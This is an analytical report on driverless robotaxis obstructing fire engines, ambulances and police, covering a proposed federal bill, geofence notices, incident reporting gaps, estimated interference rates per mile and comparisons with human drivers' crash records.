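The 30-second standard is far shorter than the wait during the December 2025 power cut, when a city employee spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo. But a company could meet it and still leave an ambulance waiting, since the employee who answers may not be able to move the car. A second deadline, from the call until the road is clear, would measure the delay that matters to the ambulance crew. The bill's performance standards could include one, but they would come up to two years after the rest of the bill.

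The bill would make the letter's demands legally binding, with deadlines and fines. It does not appear to have passed either chamber of Congress. Fischer thought lawmakers might add its provisions to a transport funding bill, because the existing funding law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. In a letter to Congress on 22 July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for the same legislation to include a voluntary AV pilot programme that could override state laws. Depending on how Congress wrote it, the programme could weaken California's rules before any federal equivalent existed.

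### What a geofence can keep out

A geofence notice that marks four blocks as closed lets a robotaxi plan a route around them without having to recognise a hose, an officer or smoke. This should work well at a large fire that lasts for hours or after a gas explosion, and the bill's 72-hour limit would cover most such emergencies.

The weakness is the time it takes to set up a geofence. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a fire engine reaches a burning building five minutes after the emergency call. The officer in charge sizes up the fire, assigns the crews and asks for a notice five minutes later. If operators take the full two minutes to comply, robotaxis can keep arriving until twelve minutes after the call. For the last seven of those minutes, an engine is in the street and the crew is laying hose. This is also when the crew is least likely to have set out cones.

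A geofence activated automatically when a dispatcher sends an engine could clear robotaxis from the block before the engine arrives. The disruption might be modest. San Francisco's fire department answers 160,000 calls a year, or about 18 an hour. If each call closed a circle 150 metres in radius for half an hour, about nine circles would be active at a time, covering roughly half of one percent of the city. Disruption would be greater in busy districts, where calls cluster, and many closures would be for medical calls that don't require clearing the street. Dispatchers could limit automatic geofences to fires, shootings and serious crashes.

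Even a geofence that takes effect immediately doesn't clear the cars already inside it. A robotaxi averaging 12 mph can travel about 640 metres in two minutes, but not if fire engines have boxed it in. If it leaves immediately, it might cross a hose or drive through a line of cones.

A geofence is even less useful for keeping robotaxis out of the way of an emergency vehicle that is still responding. A fire engine travelling at 30 mph covers a mile in two minutes, so officials would have to close its route a mile ahead and guess every turn correctly. Traffic breaks pose the same problem because they also move. The Highway Patrol said it had not communicated with Waymo about the Interstate 280 incident.

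A notice would probably have prevented few of the incidents since late 2025. The Los Angeles standoff may have been over before anyone could have sent one. In Atlanta, whether a notice would have helped depends on how long police had been at the scene, which the accounts do not include. A notice could have kept the Waymo away from the Austin intersection if police had planned to direct traffic there. Zoox already had measures for avoiding active fires, but its car still drove into the smoke at the Las Vegas fire.

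## How often it happens, and how human drivers compare

Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how often AVs interfere with responders, because regulators wrote most of their reporting rules for crashes.

### What companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires a company to report a collision that causes damage, injury or death if its automated driving software was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. SFCTA's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025) notes that the order does not require reports of blocked responders, unplanned stops or miles driven. The federal database would therefore omit a robotaxi that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes without touching it.

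The California DMV collects mileage from companies that are testing AVs, but not from those operating under a deployment permit. When Waymo moved from testing to paid service, many of its miles were no longer counted. Reported mileage in the state fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, even though robotaxi trips in San Francisco rose from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024.

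Since January 2025 the state commission has required companies to report stoppages and the obstructions they cause. SFCTA found that the first reports were heavily redacted at the companies' request, and the commission's website still listed some confidentiality claims as "under review" after more than three years.

Representative Mullin's AV Safety Data Act would require companies to publish their mileage and the number of times their cars block emergency vehicles, according to SFCTA. A House subcommittee discussed the bill in January 2026. Arizona lawmakers proposed requiring companies to report near misses, but their bill did not advance, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026).

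### Stopped cars in the crash reports

Even for collisions, the federal data show only that an AV was involved. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14118* (2026) reproduces Waymo's account of a crash in Los Angeles that February. A robotaxi had stopped in the right-hand lane behind a crashed SUV that was partly blocking the way. An emergency vehicle with its lights on drove up the next lane against the traffic, passed the robotaxi and hit its rear left side while steering towards the kerb. Nobody reported an injury.

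On that account, the robotaxi did nothing to cause the collision. The report does not record whether the robotaxi was in the responders' way, which is what matters for interference.

Two other cases look similar. Platform Aeronaut also reports a January 2026 crash in San Francisco between a stationary Waymo and a responder's vehicle. After a collision in Miami sent one person to hospital, Waymo said another vehicle had pushed a police cruiser into its stopped car, but CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reported that police were still investigating.

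Collisions with first responders' vehicles are rare. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counted 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in roughly the first nine months of 2026, two of which involved a first responder's vehicle. The Waymo was stationary in 82 of the 186. Waymo's published Los Angeles mileage rose by about 15.3 million between the end of March and the end of June, so nine months at that pace would be about 46 million miles. That is about one collision with a responder's vehicle per 23 million miles, although two collisions are too few for a reliable rate.

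### A rate for San Francisco in 2023

Interference is much more common than that. Kerr reported that San Francisco's fire department had tracked 55 incidents over six months of 2023. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), a count of 55 is consistent with a true six-month average of about 41 to 72 (95 percent confidence interval).

The mileage has to be estimated. Cruise said in August 2023 that its cars had driven more than 3 million miles, but that covers a longer period than six months and leaves out Waymo. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the miles AV companies reported in California peaked at 1.05 million a month that August. Six months at the peak would be about 6.3 million, probably including many miles with safety drivers. Something near 3 million driverless miles in the city seems reasonable, with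 2 million and 6 million as alternatives:

| Assumed driverless miles | Reports per million miles | 95 percent range | Miles per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 27.5 | 20.5 to 36 | 36,000 |
| 3 million | 18 | 14 to 24 | 55,000 |
| 6 million | 9 | 7 to 12 | 109,000 |

The middle estimate is close to the one Understanding AI published at the time, which was fewer than one reported incident per 60,000 miles. The choice of mileage matters more than the statistical range. That range is also too narrow, because incidents came in clusters. For instance, three Cruise cars blocked the same fire station on one day in May.

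The true rate could be lower than this estimate. Some reports describe minor events, and two officers filed forms about the same car at a hose drill. Some cars on the streets had safety drivers, and a few reports may involve those cars even though the estimate excludes their miles. The dates on the San Francisco Fire Department forms also suggest that the 55 reports may span more than six months.

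The actual number of incidents may be higher than the number of reports on file, because fire crews had to find time to write the reports and the forms mostly leave out police scenes. Carscoops quotes a fire official's note on a report from April 2023, which says, "I believe there are many more incidents that are not being reported." The same official described that incident as "number 3 today". Three a day would be about 550 in six months, ten times the number on file, though nobody has shown that this was a typical day. Mission Local (2023) reported that crews had written the vast majority of the reports since May, so a six-month average also understates the summer rate.

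Responders might care more about how many of their calls a robotaxi disrupts. The department handled about 80,000 calls in six months, which works out to one report per 1,450 calls. Cruise counted 168,000 interactions with emergency vehicles in the first seven months of 2023, and the city had about 43 written fire department reports on Cruise by mid-August. That is roughly one report per 3,900 interactions, most of which were probably routine.

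### Did reports grow faster than miles?

The fire department does not appear to have published a yearly total for 2024, 2025 or 2026. The Verge Today's *Driverless car chaos in SF is on the decline* cites department figures showing that incidents fell after Cruise stopped driving in late 2023. Much of that decline must be due to there being fewer cars.

Waymo's mileage has grown greatly since then. EVMagz reported 29.9 million driverless miles in San Francisco by June 2025, and Waymo reported 82.4 million for the Bay Area by June 2026. At the 2023 rate of 18 reports per million miles, the 52.5 million miles in between would have produced about 960 fire department reports, or more than two a day.

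SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists six reported AV incidents of all types on an ordinary day, Saturday 13 December 2025. Waymo was averaging about 136,000 miles a day in the Bay Area around then, which works out to about 44 incidents per million miles, with a 95 percent range of 16 to 96. As of August 2023, the city had counted 431 incidents with driverless Cruise cars over a little more than 3 million miles, or about 140 per million.

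By these figures, reports grew more slowly than miles driven. However, one Saturday is a small sample, the companies differ, and the city drew its two counts from somewhat different sources. Waymo's mileage also includes suburbs outside San Francisco. Residents may also have gotten used to stuck robotaxis and stopped calling about them.

Austin's figures are harder to use. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reports that the city received complaints about 172 Waymo incidents between July 2024 and early March 2026 and deemed 33.7 percent of them safety issues. Waymo reports 15.8 million miles in the city by the end of March, so that is about 11 complaints per million miles, nearly 4 of them about safety. The published total doesn't separate blocked responders from other complaints. The Texas Tribune (2026) counts 230 issues with all companies' cars since 2023, including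 collisions and cars that ignored police officers' directions. Neither total is broken down by month, so they don't show whether complaints kept pace with Waymo's mileage, which almost quintupled between June 2025 and March 2026.

### Human drivers at the same scenes

San Francisco's form was meant for unusual occurrences, and human drivers fail to pull over for sirens fairly often, so the city's published counts cover only AVs. They can't show whether a robotaxi is worse than the driver it replaces.

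Human drivers do many of the same things. Nicholson and colleagues told the commission that California fines drivers $490 for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle. States ban driving over fire hoses because people do it, and Fire Engineering was writing about ordinary motorists when it warned of small cars getting stuck on supply lines.

Human drivers kill dozens of American police officers, firefighters, tow-truck operators and other roadside workers in a typical year. No driverless robotaxi appears to have killed a responder, but that is weak evidence that robotaxis are safer around them. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so even 50 such deaths a year would be about one per 60 billion miles. At that rate, a death would be very unlikely in the few hundred million miles that robotaxis have driven.

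To match the 2023 robotaxis' rate of lesser interference, 18 incidents per million miles, human drivers in San Francisco would have to cause about 63,000 incidents a year, or roughly two for every five fire department calls. SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023) reports that AVs drove about 7 million miles in the city in 2022, or 0.2 percent of all traffic, which puts total traffic at about 3.5 billion miles a year.

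If a slow response to a siren counts, human drivers could easily reach that number. An engine crossing a busy city probably meets at least one such driver on many of its runs. But the number seems far too high for drivers who go through caution tape or sit beside a working fire engine for ten minutes while firefighters shout at them. Human drivers were probably much better than the robotaxis of 2023 at leaving a scene when told to, but may have been no better at getting out of a fire engine's way.

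### Waymo's crash comparison

The evidence on crashes is much better. Waymo publishes a comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers, covering 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Waymo's own staff produce it, using crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA and that other researchers can check.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
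| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent |

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same cities, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury benchmark, because an estimated 32 percent of human injury crashes are not reported to police. This increase favours Waymo, but without it the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be 74 percent.

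Earlier studies found similar gaps. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison at 7.1 million miles in which Waymo had 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Insurance claims avoid the problem of crashes not reported to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers, and 90 percent fewer than for people driving recent cars with driver assistance.

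Results for one company don't apply to another. Cruise claimed 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo and Cruise with Uber drivers in San Francisco and found a lower crash rate for Waymo but a higher one for Cruise. Chen and Shladover thought Cruise's human baseline might have included some crashes twice, but warned that their own samples were too small for firm conclusions.

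None of these studies measures delay, and Waymo's comparison leaves out any incident in which nothing touched its car.

### What minutes of delay cost

The harm from a delay depends heavily on the patient's condition. A few minutes make no medical difference for a broken wrist, but resuscitation courses commonly teach that the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7 to 10 percentage points for each minute without CPR and a defibrillator.

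No one appears to have shown that an AV changed a patient's outcome. In the Cruise case of August 2023, the fire chief declined to blame the cars for the patient's death, and Austin's medical service said the blocking of an ambulance in March 2026 had no significant effect on care.

The longest documented delay is 40 minutes, for an ambulance during San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025. Dispatchers sent it towards Natoma and Seventh streets at 5:14 p.m., but a disabled Waymo blocked it, according to SFMTA. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The agency's filing doesn't include the patient's condition or the outcome, so harm from the delay can't be ruled out.

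The lack of proven deaths is also weak evidence that the delays are safe. Suppose one blocked call in 100 is a cardiac arrest that nobody has started treating, and the AV delays the crew by two minutes. If each minute lowers the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, that is one extra death for every 500 incidents. At that rate, we would expect about 0.1 extra deaths across San Francisco's 55 reports, so there would probably be none even if the danger were real. Proving that a particular delay killed someone would be even harder, because most people whose hearts stop outside hospital die anyway.

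### Fewer crashes against rare interference

Maxwell reports that Waymo told CNN incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. The crash figures support a stronger argument for Waymo. The company estimates that its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, or about 0.2 fewer per million miles. At the 2023 rate of 18 interference reports per million miles, one in 90 reported incidents would have to cause a death or serious injury to cancel that benefit. In the cardiac arrest example, one in 500 does. That example leaves out fires and injuries, but they would have to add a great deal of harm to cancel the benefit.

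This comparison favours Waymo on an average day. It offers little support for Cruise, which accounted for most of the 2023 reports and may have crashed more often than human drivers.

The main reply is that average days are the wrong ones to look at. As SFCTA put it, an AV fleet "shares a single driver", so its errors can multiply as the fleet grows, and one fault can stop many cars on the same evening, as happened in the power cut. On 20 December, SFMTA counted 42 AV incidents in ten hours, compared with six on the whole of the previous Saturday. The fire department had 58 percent more calls than usual in the 24 hours from that morning, so the extra incidents came when responders had less time than usual to deal with them. The department's dispatch records show that Waymos disrupted three of 801 calls, or one in 267. That is about five times the 2023 figure, though the city drew the two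 figures from different kinds of record.

Because Waymo's cars all use the same driving software, the company can also correct a fault in every car within weeks. There is no equivalent way to teach a city's motorists to pull over for emergency vehicles. How much this helps depends on whether Waymo finds the fault before it causes problems in an earthquake or a large fire.

The crash figures mainly help show whether a city is better off with robotaxis, and Waymo has a strong case that it is. They are a poor reason to tolerate interference, because a car can avoid hitting pedestrians without blocking ambulances. Some fixes involve a trade-off, since a car that leaves a fire scene quickly may pass closer to the people working there, but answering the hotline within a minute doesn't add that risk.
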